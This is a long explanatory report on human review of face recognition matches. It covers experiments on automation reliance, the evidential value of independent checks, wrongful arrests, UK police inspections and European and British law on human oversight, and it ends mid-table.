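Reviewers at work usually know what the algorithm decided, unlike the volunteers in the veto calculation, who judged each pair without that information. Knowing should help, since reviewers could accept the algorithm's answer when unsure and reject it when it is plainly wrong. In experiments, people who see a better algorithm's answers do become more accurate than they were alone, but on average they still do worse than the algorithm, with one marginal exception.

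### Better than alone, worse than the algorithm

In a typical experiment, people judge some pairs of faces unaided, then judge other pairs with the algorithm's answer, "same" or "different", shown on screen. They may follow or ignore it. Carragher and Hancock published five such experiments in 2023. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) pooled the data of 101 people from the first two. When these people saw answers from a system that got 82 of 84 pairs right (97.6%), their accuracy rose from 75.8% to 85.0%, but they still made between 12 and 13 mistakes on average, compared with the system's 2.

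The 2024 paper also reports a new experiment with 160 Americans recruited online. They judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with a system that was right 95% of the time. The researchers told them this figure and excluded anyone who couldn't recall it afterwards. Accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with the system, so people were again less accurate than the system itself.

Most participants expected to score below the system's 95% accuracy, although they could have matched it by copying every answer. Before the aided half, 127 of the 160 predicted less than 95%, 21 predicted exactly 95%, and only 12 (7.5%) predicted more. The average prediction was 81.5%. The researchers suggest that participants may have known they would reject correct answers, or may have picked a number between the system's accuracy and their own, which they estimated at only 64%.

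Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, used harder pairs and less time. The 129 participants saw each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After it vanished, they gave an answer, saw the system's answer, and gave a final answer from memory. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still below the system's 92.3%. The system helped most after two-second views, when people changed their minds more often, but final accuracy varied little with viewing time, from 77.6% after two seconds to 79.8% after ten.

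These shortfalls are large compared with what people could achieve by using the system well. Bartlett and colleagues measured this inefficiency in the 2023 experiments, and they point out that it also appears when people use automated aids for visual search and for estimating numbers. By a rough calculation with the best-weights formula, a judge who is right 75.8% of the time could raise a system's accuracy from 97.6% to about 98%, if their errors were unrelated and the judge knew the system's scores. The participants averaged 85.0%, which is lower than the 86.7% that someone would have averaged by tossing a coin before each pair to choose between their own answer and the system's.

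### Overturned answers and accepted errors

People who see an algorithm's answer can lose accuracy by overturning its correct answers, which psychologists call "disuse" or "under-reliance", or by accepting its wrong ones, which they call "misuse" or "over-reliance".

The system made two mistakes in the 40 aided pairs. On average, the 160 Americans corrected 1.1 of those mistakes but also overturned about 2.6 of the 38 correct answers, so they introduced more than two mistakes for every one they fixed.

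In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) showed 110 Londoners 160 pairs of faces, only 16 of which showed two different people. Participants also saw the real output of a research algorithm that was right on all 160 pairs, and the researchers told them it had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier tests. No participant got a perfect score, although copying the algorithm's answers would have given them one.

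In the experiment with time pressure, people rejected at least one in seven of the system's correct answers. This minimum is calculated from their final accuracy, assuming they accepted all the system's mistakes.

Whether overturning does more harm than good depends on how often the algorithm is wrong. Let e be the share of pairs on which it is wrong, k the share of its mistakes that people correct, and o the share of its correct answers that they overturn. Then

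team accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − o) + e × k

and the team beats the algorithm only if e × k is greater than (1 − e) × o. The 160 Americans corrected about 56% of mistakes (k = 0.56) made by a system with a 5% error rate (e = 0.05), so they could afford to overturn fewer than 3% of its correct answers. They overturned about 7%. If the algorithm were wrong on one pair in 500 and people still corrected 56% of its mistakes, they could afford to overturn only about one correct answer in 900.

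### Why more trust does not produce a team gain

People who trust the algorithm more overturn fewer of its correct answers. But they also accept more of its mistakes, because they trust all its answers more, not just the correct ones.

In the 2024 experiment, 130 people said beforehand that they trusted the system to help them, and 30 said they didn't. With its help, the typical truster improved by 10 percentage points and the typical sceptic by about 6. But when the system was wrong, trusters gave the right answer 53% of the time and sceptics 67%. Without help, both groups had been right on about 78% of the same kind of pairs. Each person saw only two of the system's mistakes, so the size of the difference between the groups is uncertain, but its direction is as expected.

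If people trust the algorithm enough to accept every answer, they correct none of its errors, and the team is exactly as accurate as the algorithm alone. More trust can therefore at best bring people up to the algorithm's level. To exceed it, they have to distrust the algorithm when it is wrong. Only 8 of the 160 participants accepted every answer.

In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, people's confidence in their own answers was a poor guide to which answers to distrust. People who had only guessed switched to the system's answer on 30% of pairs when it was right and on 33% when it was wrong. Those who had answered "definitely" switched on about 7% of pairs in both cases. People were therefore more likely to switch when they were unsure, but whether the system was right made almost no difference. Their "definitely" answers were right only 74% of the time. When such an answer conflicted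 with the system's, the system was right at least four times as often as the person, so even the most confident participants should have switched.

Wrong answers also sway people who have been told to ignore them. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) labelled pairs on screen as "same" or "different", as if software had judged them, and people were less accurate on the wrongly labelled pairs in all three experiments. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened even when people were told to ignore the labels. After a round in which every label was correct and people learned how they had done, they relied on the labels more and made more errors when wrong ones appeared. An accurate algorithm gives reviewers long runs of correct answers, so they will probably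 come to trust it in much the same way.

Harder tasks also seem to increase reliance on the algorithm. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* reports that people followed a fictional algorithm more when masks covered the faces. Relying more on the algorithm for a hard pair of faces is sensible if it is more accurate than people on that pair, but dangerous if the pair is also hard for the algorithm.

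### Some people do beat the algorithm

In the 2024 experiment, 37 of the 160 participants scored higher than the system's 95%, and 15 of them got every pair right. Luck does not explain the perfect scores, because only three or four people would have scored 100% if everyone had corrected the system's mistakes and overturned its correct answers at the average rates.

Carragher and colleagues suggest that agencies could recruit people like these, who tended to be good at matching faces and to trust the system. But a standard face matching test would not have separated those who beat the system from those who only equalled it, because both groups averaged about 85% to 86% unaided. Participants in the new experiment also judged only 40 aided pairs each, so those who scored 100% might not keep that up over thousands of pairs.

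It is also unclear that people who are more accurate than an algorithm need to see its answer. Kokje and colleagues had 94 students judge four blocks of 48 pairs, one block unaided and three with the real answers of FaceNet, an open network published in 2015. FaceNet was right on about 93% of the pairs. It was beaten by 30 students in the unaided block, 30 when it was labelled as 95% accurate, 31 when it was labelled as 70% accurate, and 40 when its accuracy was labelled as unknown. The students' average accuracy did not differ significantly between the three labels and was below FaceNet's with each of them. If an agency can find people who are more accurate than its algorithm, it may do better to collect their answers separately and combine them with the algorithm's scores.

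### Changing what the reviewer sees

When an algorithm answers only "same" or "different", people can't tell how close it came to the opposite answer. A similarity score would show which answers are worth checking, and two experiments suggest that it matters whether people see the score alone or with the algorithm's answer.

Mueller and colleagues showed about half of their participants only the algorithm's scores, rescaled so that 0.5 was the threshold, and the others only its verdicts. The two groups had almost identical sensitivity, and the algorithm improved it equally in both. But people who saw scores changed their ratings less when a score was close to 0.5, while people who saw verdicts moved just as far towards the algorithm's answer when the score they couldn't see was close to 0.5 as when it was far from it.

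The verdicts also made people readier to answer "match", because nine pairs in ten were mated and the algorithm's answer was usually "match". This bias affected even the ratings people gave before they saw the algorithm's answer for that pair, and it began within the first quarter of the session. As a result, they missed more of the non-mated pairs, which at a border would be impostors. In a separate experiment by Kokje and colleagues with 78 people, overall accuracy did not fall significantly when only 10% or 5% of pairs were non-mated, but people again leaned towards "match".

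When Kokje and colleagues showed a similarity percentage alongside the verdict, accuracy rose by only 1.13 points, and all of the benefit came on pairs that FaceNet had got right. FaceNet's mistakes had scores clustered around the threshold, so the percentage could have warned people about them, but people did not use it that way. It made them more confident in their answers, and they relied on the algorithm more.

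Similarity percentages did not help people search candidate lists either. Italy's police use a system called SARI, which returns 50 candidates from a database of more than 10 million images, each with a similarity percentage. Officers are sometimes told to disregard these percentages. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) imitated the system with 180 untrained people. Each person did ten trials, studying a face for five seconds and then looking for it in a list of 50. Half of the lists didn't contain the face.

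People gave the correct response for about 64% of lists without percentages, 58% with them, and 59% when told to ignore them. With 60 people in each group, these differences were not statistically significant. The layout mattered more. People who saw several faces at once in a grid were right 67% of the time, compared with 56% to 57% for those who saw four in a column or one at a time. When the face wasn't in the list, people still picked somebody 28% of the time with the grid and about 40% of the time with the other layouts.

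Naser and colleagues' task partly tested memory, although people could open the studied face beside any candidate. The study also compared groups of people only with one another, so its results can't show whether any group did better than the software.

### Answering first

If seeing the algorithm's answer biases people, they could commit to their own answer before seeing it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tried this in a second paper, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, again with FaceNet. They first let 80 people request the algorithm's answer when they wanted it, which they did on 27% of pairs. Accuracy was no different from when the answer was always on screen. People followed the algorithm more when they had asked for its answer, but they missed its correct answers on pairs where they hadn't asked.

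Another 86 people judged 40 pairs of faces under each of three arrangements. They saw no answer from the algorithm, saw its answer alongside the faces, or saw its answer only if it contradicted the one they had just given. In the last arrangement they could then change their answer, and their average accuracy was 93.17%, against 92.5% for FaceNet alone, which is the marginal exception to the general pattern.

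In the published results, people's first answers were right about 88% of the time, and they disagreed with FaceNet on about 15% of pairs. FaceNet was right in 64% of these disagreements. People switched to its answer in 59% of the cases where it was right, but in only 16% of those where it was wrong. So, unlike the participants in the time-pressure experiment, they could tell to a useful extent when the algorithm had made a mistake. Their task was also easier, because the faces were cropped to a standard format and photographed only minutes apart.

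| Share of all pairs | Answer alongside the faces | Answer only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers overturned | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Wrong answers accepted after people saw them | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Wrong answers that people had given independently | (not separable) | 1.92% |
| Final accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

People who answered before seeing the algorithm's answer overturned fewer answers and adopted fewer of the algorithm's errors. But when a person and FaceNet independently made the same mistake, no warning appeared and the mistake stood. Counting those cases, people agreed with more wrong answers (2.82% of pairs) than when they saw the algorithm's answer from the start.

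The gain over the algorithm, 0.67 points or about a quarter of a pair per person, is too small to rely on. The standard error would be about 0.4 points even if all 3,440 decisions had been independent, and decisions by the same person about the same faces are not. The difference in accuracy between the two arrangements was also not statistically significant.

### Would professionals do better?

All these experiments simplify the reviewer's job, and some of the simplifications could make people look worse than they would be at work.

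Several of the systems were simulated. The network used in the 101-person and time-pressure experiments made no mistakes on their pairs, so the researchers turned its closest calls into wrong answers. In the 2024 experiment, they added two mistakes to the network's own two. People might have treated a real product differently. But planting mistakes gives people more to correct, so it should favour the team. People also fell short in the experiments that used an algorithm's real answers, except when they answered first.

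Most of the participants were members of the public. Daily experience may not help much, since *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* found that passport officers who used such a system at work did no better than students on its candidate lists. A more serious omission is that none of these experiments tested forensic facial examiners, whose skill might also make them better at judging when to overrule an algorithm. Regular users might also trust the system more. Of the 30 people who distrusted it at the start of the 2024 experiment, 14 said afterwards that it had helped them. Greater trust should lead people to overturn fewer of the system's answers but accept more of its errors.

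Mueller and colleagues' volunteers gave more than 320 ratings in an average of 22 minutes, or about four seconds per rating. Extra seconds helped little in the experiment with time pressure, though examiners might make better use of extra hours. That pace is not so unrealistic for officers who check an e-gate queue or a phone in the street.

Participants also got little or no feedback, so they could not learn which kinds of answers to doubt. Feedback might teach them this if it covered enough of the algorithm's mistakes. But with an accurate algorithm, feedback will mostly confirm that the algorithm was right, which made people accept more errors in Fysh and Bindemann's work. Reviewers at work also seldom get complete feedback, because nobody may ever discover that they rejected a true match.

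### Has anyone shown a gain over a current algorithm?

None of these experiments shows that a person and an algorithm together are, on average, more accurate than a current algorithm alone. The table covers the four arrangements that report enough figures from before and after people saw the algorithm's answer, plus the one in which Kokje and colleagues showed the answer alongside the faces. The coin-toss figure is the average of the person's and the algorithm's accuracy.

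| Experiment | People alone | Algorithm alone | Coin toss | People with the algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock's first two experiments, 2023 | 75.8% | 97.6% | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| Carragher and colleagues, 2024 | 82.2% | 95.0% | 88.6% | 91.3% |
| Hua and colleagues, 2025 | 65.3% | 92.3% | 78.8% | 78.9% |
| Kokje and colleagues, answer alongside the faces | about 88% | 92.5% | about 90% | 92.3% |
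| Kokje and colleagues, answer only after disagreement | about 88% | 92.5% | about 90% | 93.2% |

People came close to the algorithm's accuracy only when their own was within about four points of it. When the gap was 20 points or more, they did about as well as the coin toss. Five rows can't prove that the gap is the cause, because the experiments differ in too many other ways. But the pattern resembles the proximal accuracy rule for fusion, and it gives no reason to expect a gain from people who are much less accurate than their algorithm.

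The only gain came with a 2015 network that was wrong on one pair in 13. The research algorithm that Mueller and colleagues used is the closest to current products, but it scored perfectly, so people could not improve on it. A fair test of teams, like a fair test of examiners, would need pairs that are hard for a 2026 algorithm, mixed with a realistic number of easy ones. If the algorithm were wrong on one pair in 500, a reviewer who judged 1,000 pairs would see about two of its mistakes. Overturning two of its 998 correct answers would cancel the benefit of catching both.

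## What can a reviewer check apart from the two faces?

A reviewer who only compares the two photographs repeats the algorithm's task, usually less accurately. But a reviewer can also check things other than the two faces. The candidate may have been at work when the crime happened, or phone and payment records may place them in another town. The person on the video may be much shorter than the candidate, or have a tattoo that the candidate lacks. The gallery photograph may be fifteen years old, or the crime-scene image may be too blurred to justify a search.

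Facts like these are useful because the algorithm did not use them to pick the candidate. It compared the culprit's face with millions of others and returned the most similar one, so even a wrong candidate will look like the culprit. But the search gives no reason to expect that a wrong candidate was at the scene.

### What one independent fact is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how large the difference can be. In terms of odds,

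odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the candidate is the right person, divided by the chance of seeing it if they are not. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that the candidate is the right person.

The table is for a match that is as likely to be right as wrong, roughly as with the poor photographs in the veto example. The reviewers' error rates are those of Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers on the most convincing false matches. The rates for phone records and for records showing that the person was elsewhere are assumptions.

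| Evidence | Chance if right person | Chance if wrong person | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the match is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer says "same" | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 76% |
| Two reviewers say "same" | 45% | 4.4% | 10 | 91% |
| Candidate's phone was near the scene | 60% | 1% | 60 | 98% |
| One reviewer says "different" | 33% | 79% | 0.42 | 29% |
| Two reviewers say "different" | 11% | 62% | 0.17 | 15% |
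| A reliable record places the candidate elsewhere | 0.1% | 20% | 0.005 | 0.5% |

The rows with two reviewers assume that their mistakes are unrelated. The same resemblance would mislead both, so a second review adds less than these rows show. Even if their mistakes were unrelated, two reviewers who agree would move the odds only about a sixth as far as one phone record. A record of being elsewhere moves the odds further still. Even if such records were wrong for one culprit in 50 instead of one in 1,000, the probability that the person is the culprit would be 9%, which is lower than after two reviewers reject the match.

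The gap is wider with good photographs, where 330 matches in 331 were right before review. If one reviewer then says "different", the match is still 99.3% likely to be right. The record that the person was elsewhere lowers that probability to 62%, enough to make an officer look again. It also discards very few true matches, so its break-even cost ratio is under 2, compared with about 138 for the volunteers' veto.

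A fact is weaker evidence when more wrong candidates share it. If the gallery holds mostly local people, perhaps one wrong candidate in ten would have been near the scene. The phone record's likelihood ratio would then drop from 60 to 6, which is less than two independent reviewers could provide. Living in the same city as the victim would be even weaker evidence.

A missing alibi is also weak evidence, because most innocent people cannot prove where they spent a particular evening two years ago. In the example, 80% of wrongly matched people have no record of where they were, so failing to produce one raises the probability that the match is correct only from 50% to about 56%.

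None of these checks requires skill at recognizing faces, and software could do some of them, such as comparing a candidate's height or prison dates with the case file. People supply this evidence now mainly because the search software receives only images, and because someone has to call the employer or question the victim.

### Arrests that one check could have prevented

Detroit police searched with an image from surveillance video, and the software returned an old booking photograph of Porcha Woodruff. According to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026), officers then put a driver's licence photograph of her in a lineup, although a newer one existed, and the victim picked it. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit did not mention a pregnancy.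 Asking the victim about it would probably have cleared Woodruff. A court later dismissed the charges, but she lost her lawsuit against the Detroit police.

A detective in Florence, Kentucky, accepted a face recognition match that identified Alain Vizcay Osorio as the man who had presented a fraudulent check at a bank. Police arrested and jailed Osorio in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he wasn't at the bank at the time. The detective could have checked where Osorio was at the time of the transaction before seeking a warrant. According to the complaint in Osorio's lawsuit, the department's own policy already treated matches as leads that cannot establish identity by themselves.

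In November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss Osorio's suit. In the ruling, quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he wrote that the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". For now, he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which shields officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law. He saw good reason to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

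The ruling comes from one district judge at an early stage of the case, and the detective denies wrongdoing. But the judge's reasoning is relevant to what a warrant application should contain. A magistrate who reads only that police have "identified" a suspect cannot tell whether they relied on a bank's records or on a resemblance between two faces.

Police in Florida arrested a man named Dillon after software matched his photograph to an image of a suspect who had allegedly tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that he told officers he had been more than 300 miles away, and that the match was their key evidence against this alibi. Police could have checked the alibi against phone, payment or travel records for that day. Dillon was later cleared, and in June 2026 he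 joined an American Civil Liberties Union lawsuit against the Jacksonville Beach police and others.

McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, traces wrongful arrests in Jacksonville to the same mistake. Police treated the software's candidates as probable cause, the level of suspicion US law requires for an arrest, instead of investigating each one independently.

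Alvi Choudhury, whom police in England arrested for a burglary, also offered evidence that he had work meetings 100 miles away in Southampton on the day of the burglary, according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. Police had his photograph only because of a wrongful arrest in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out. The second arrest added another photograph, and he fears that it will lead to more false matches.

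Dillon's and Choudhury's cases show that access to independent evidence is not enough. The officers knew of an alibi in each case but gave the match more weight. An unchecked alibi is weak evidence, since guilty people also say they were somewhere else. But an officer can check it, and the result can change the odds much more than the match did.

These cases cannot show how often such checks fail, because nobody writes a news story when an investigator rules out a wrong candidate after one phone call. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US by March 2026, most of them of Black people. One of the nine, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. CBS News put the number of wrongful arrests at over a dozen in June. The true number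 is probably higher, because a suspect may never learn that the case began with a face search.

### What inspectors found in English and Welsh police forces

British police rules make the investigator responsible for corroborating a match. After a search, an operator verifies the match and passes it to the investigating officer, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The operator compares the faces, and the officer can check the match against the other evidence in the case.

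HMICFRS, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, reported in November 2026 on how well this works for searches made after a crime, including those by the National Crime Agency. Police ran 291,341 such searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). Someone therefore had candidates to check from roughly 216,000 searches. The figures don't show how many of the candidates were the right person.

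Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". The inspectors also found that some investigators did not always make enough corroborative enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the result so heavily that they took inappropriate action.

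It is unclear how many cases "some" and "a small number" refer to. One in 1,000 of the searches that returned a candidate would be about 216 cases a year, while one in 100,000 would be about two. According to CaraComp, the inspectors found that forces did not always log their use of the software, so the records that could settle the question are incomplete.

Part of the trouble may be that the match looks to the investigator as if two sources had confirmed it, because an algorithm ranked the candidate highly and a trained operator agreed. But both used the same two photographs. CaraComp makes a similar mistake when it lists the agreement of "a second trained person" among the evidence that should confirm a match. A second person can catch a careless error by the first, but comparing the same photographs again doesn't provide independent evidence.

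The inspectors also found that the algorithm wrongly flags people from ethnic minorities more often, so the same kind of result can be much weaker evidence against one person than against another. CaraComp cites an extreme example from the Federation of American Scientists, in which the top-performing system of March 2025 made 358 times as many false matches among West African women older than 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. If true matches were equally common in both groups, the odds that a match was right would be 358 times lower for the women. An investigator who sees only a face and a score cannot know this, though some cases would need more corroboration than others.

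Reviewers can prevent some false matches by rejecting unsuitable images before the search begins. The inspectors found that users had uploaded blurred images and images containing several faces. Rejecting these takes no special skill at matching faces. In Pangelinan and colleagues' tests with shrunken mugshots, even ten networks together recognised fewer than half of enrolled people from a very poor image, so refusing to search with one loses few good leads.

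### When a witness picks the algorithm's look-alike

Police often try to corroborate a match by showing the candidate's photograph to a witness. In the US, they usually place it among five photographs of people known to be innocent, called fillers. If the witness picks the candidate, the police appear to have a second source of evidence. In many of the known wrongful arrests, according to Argueta and colleagues, this choice seems to have been the only evidence for the arrest. They list nine cases in which a witness wrongly picked the candidate from a lineup, including Woodruff's, Gatlin's and Dillon's.

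The algorithm searched for faces like the culprit's, and the witness remembers the culprit's face, so a wrong candidate enters the lineup at an unfair disadvantage. That disadvantage grows with the size of the gallery.

Argueta and colleagues recruited 104 participants at the University of Notre Dame and tested this with police mugshots of Black men. To imitate a witness's memory, each participant held a photograph of a "culprit" and sorted eight other photographs into those that showed him and those that didn't, until they got them all right. After a minute's break, they looked at six photographs one at a time and said whether each was the culprit. Five showed fillers, and the other showed either the culprit or the wrong man whom an open face recognition network ranked first in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. Each participant did this for six culprits.

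| Sixth photograph | Participant picked it | Participant picked a filler | Participant picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Look-alike from 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Look-alike from 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Look-alike from 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

These percentages give the likelihood ratio of a witness's choice. With the gallery of 500, participants were 6.7 times as likely to pick the culprit as the look-alike, so a pick is moderately good evidence. With the gallery of 24,000, the ratio falls to 2.7, slightly less than the 3.2 for one untrained reviewer who says "same". Police searches use far larger galleries, such as the one of about 49 million photographs in the search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan. If witnesses picked look-alikes from such a gallery as often as they picked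 the culprit, the ratio would be 1 and the lineup would add no evidence.

The study used too few faces to estimate how fast the ratio falls. The 20.2% comes from only 21 picks in 104 lineups, and those lineups used six culprits. Participants studied clear photographs for several minutes, while a real witness may have glimpsed a stranger under stress some weeks earlier. Worse memory would probably make witnesses pick the culprit less often, but it might also make them pick the look-alike less often.

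Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make people more confident in their wrong choices, but this is less certain. Among people who picked somebody from the lineup, average confidence was 5.8 out of 10 for the gallery of 500, 5.4 for the gallery of 5,000 and 6.2 for the largest gallery. The difference between the smallest and largest galleries was not statistically significant. The averages also include people who picked a filler.

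In the experiment, the look-alike went straight from the network into the lineup. Police usually have an examiner choose from a list of candidates first. In the Williams case, the examiner picked the ninth of 243. Argueta and colleagues doubt that this step would change their conclusion, and it might make the problem worse, because an examiner picks the candidate who looks most like the culprit to a human, and the witness is likely to see the same resemblance.

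Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, police who used face recognition to identify a suspect must have other evidence that the suspect committed the crime before they hold a lineup. The American Psychological Association's guidelines for eyewitness evidence make a similar recommendation for all suspects. The rule is useful because a lineup works best when police found the suspect by some means other than resemblance. If phone records have already placed the suspect near the scene, the odds of guilt before the lineup are much higher, and a false pick by the witness does less damage.

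### Compare the faces before reading the file

Independent evidence can also bias the face comparison if the reviewer sees it too early. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 Americans played an examiner in two simulated searches. Each search showed a real surveillance image of a suspect and three candidates that the software had supposedly found. The candidates were similar-looking people whose photos came from the internet. They were presumably innocent, so the right answer was always "none of them".

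In one search, each of the three candidates came with a short note. One note described convictions for similar crimes, another described being in prison when the crime took place, and the third described service in the Coast Guard. The researchers randomly assigned the notes to the three faces. Of the 84 participants who picked someone, 51.2% picked the face with the note about similar convictions, 26.2% the face with the note about prison, and 22.6% the face with the note about the Coast Guard. Participants also rated a face as more like the suspect's when it came with the note about similar convictions (3.53 on a seven-point scale) than when it came with the note about the Coast Guard (3.14).

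A criminal record may be legitimate evidence about who committed a crime, but it also changed how similar the faces looked. If the reviewer reports a strong facial resemblance and the investigator then adds the suspect's record, the record counts twice. If the record has a likelihood ratio of 3, counting it once raises a 50% probability of guilt to 75%, while counting it twice raises it to 90%.

More surprisingly, about 22 participants chose as the culprit a man who was in prison at the time of the crime, according to the note beside his face. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that inattentive participants noticed the word "prison" but not the dates, and took it as a sign of guilt. Participants were indeed inattentive, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had read. Even a fact that rules out a candidate may therefore not help if it is only one line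 on a crowded screen. Somebody has to ask separately whether the candidate could have been at the crime scene and write down the answer.

In the other search, the candidates again had randomly assigned labels, this time similarity scores of 98, 90 and 84. People thought a face looked more like the suspect's when it had a higher score, but they chose the three candidates almost equally often. One search used Black men's faces and the other used White men's, so it is unclear whether notes sway decisions more than scores do. Each search also used only one suspect and showed everyone the same three candidates.

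The participants had no training, but professionals in related work can be biased too. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2006 study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments when they were led to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. In a 2012 study, researchers shuffled fingerprint search results. Examiners spent longer on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match.

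Stewart and Kukucka recommend that examiners first compare the faces and record a decision without seeing case details, scores or the software's ranking. They can then see the scores and revise the decision if they document the change. A second examiner should check the result without knowing the first one's answer. The British split between operator and investigator would suit this procedure, as long as the operator doesn't see the suspect's record and the investigator doesn't treat the operator's answer as settled.

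The order has little downside, because nobody loses any evidence. It also means that an investigator already knows the file if he looks at the faces again, which limits what he can learn from them. His time is better spent on questions he can't answer from the photographs.

Stewart and Kukucka also suggest that agencies measure their reviewers by adding to candidate lists the faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as similar-looking people who had died before it. In a lineup, a witness who picks a filler, someone known to be innocent, has plainly made a mistake, but a candidate list has no fillers, so a wrong pick looks the same as a right one. Each time a reviewer picked one of the added faces, the agency would record an error that it would otherwise discover only after an arrest.

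## Should a person decide even when this adds no accuracy?

With good photographs and a strict threshold, reviewers discard far more true matches than false ones. An agency that cared only about accuracy would let the software identify people alone, but European law often requires a person to be involved anyway, or soon will. Some of the rules exist to reduce false matches, so their value depends on how accurate the reviewers are. Others protect something else, such as a suspect's chance to argue with whoever decides, and would make sense even if the reviewer never corrected a match.

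### What European and British law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rule. It covers remote biometric identification, in which the person being identified usually takes no active part. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, bars an organisation from acting on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

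The rule is meant to improve accuracy, but it addresses only false matches. The Act's preamble, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies it by the "significant consequences for persons in the case of an incorrect match". A second reviewer removes false matches, but two reviewers as error-prone as the volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' study would together reject more than half of the true matches. The preamble also lets the system's operator be one of the two reviewers. The article doesn't specify whether the second reviewer may see the first one's answer, which would make the second check less useful.

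EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for police, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. In these uses, a false match can get someone detained or kept out of a country. A country that used the whole exception would therefore require less checking for these uses than for others where mistakes do less harm.

None of this is binding yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics among these systems. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, the start date is August 2, 2028.

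From December 2027, police will also have to follow a rule that doesn't depend on anybody comparing faces. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a search of recorded images. To search for a known suspect or convict, they need approval within 48 hours from a judge or an authority whose decisions a court can review. They don't need approval for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" from verifiable facts linked to the offence, which probably includes most searches with a crime-scene image.

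Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, is older and broader. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for the UK public sector, lists the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome of such decisions. These rights don't depend on the reviewer being more accurate than the machine. But the guide also requires human review to be competent and "more than a token gesture", so a reviewer who approves everything isn't enough.

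The UK loosened its version of Article 22 in February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Face matching mostly remains under the stricter rules, because the law treats biometric data used to identify people as sensitive. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, police may not base a significant decision solely on automated processing of sensitive data unless the person has explicitly consented or the law requires or authorises it.

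A police decision counts as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and ministers may issue regulations on what qualifies as such involvement. The test for the intelligence services is easier to meet. Their process need only include "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", which an official would have even if they approved every match without looking.

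The British test applies to the decision, while the EU's two-person rule applies to the identification. So a British officer who never compared the photographs but weighed the match against the other evidence before deciding whether to make an arrest would probably count as meaningfully involved.

The British Act gives suspects the right to receive information, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result, but only when the decision was solely automated. If a reviewer's brief look at the faces counts as meaningful human involvement, the suspect loses those rights. LOTI notes that other rules on human review and transparency will still apply in many cases.

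### What a person can do besides correct errors

In the US, more than forty government policies require some human oversight of algorithms. In *Humans in the Loop*, the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticise what they call the "slap a human in it" strategy, in which regulators add a person without saying what the person is for. Nobody can then judge whether adding one worked. They list nine roles for a human, several of which have nothing to do with accuracy. The last column applies their list to a reviewer who only compares two faces.

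| Role | Purpose | Can a face reviewer fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, and allow for unusual circumstances | Sometimes, mostly with poor photographs |
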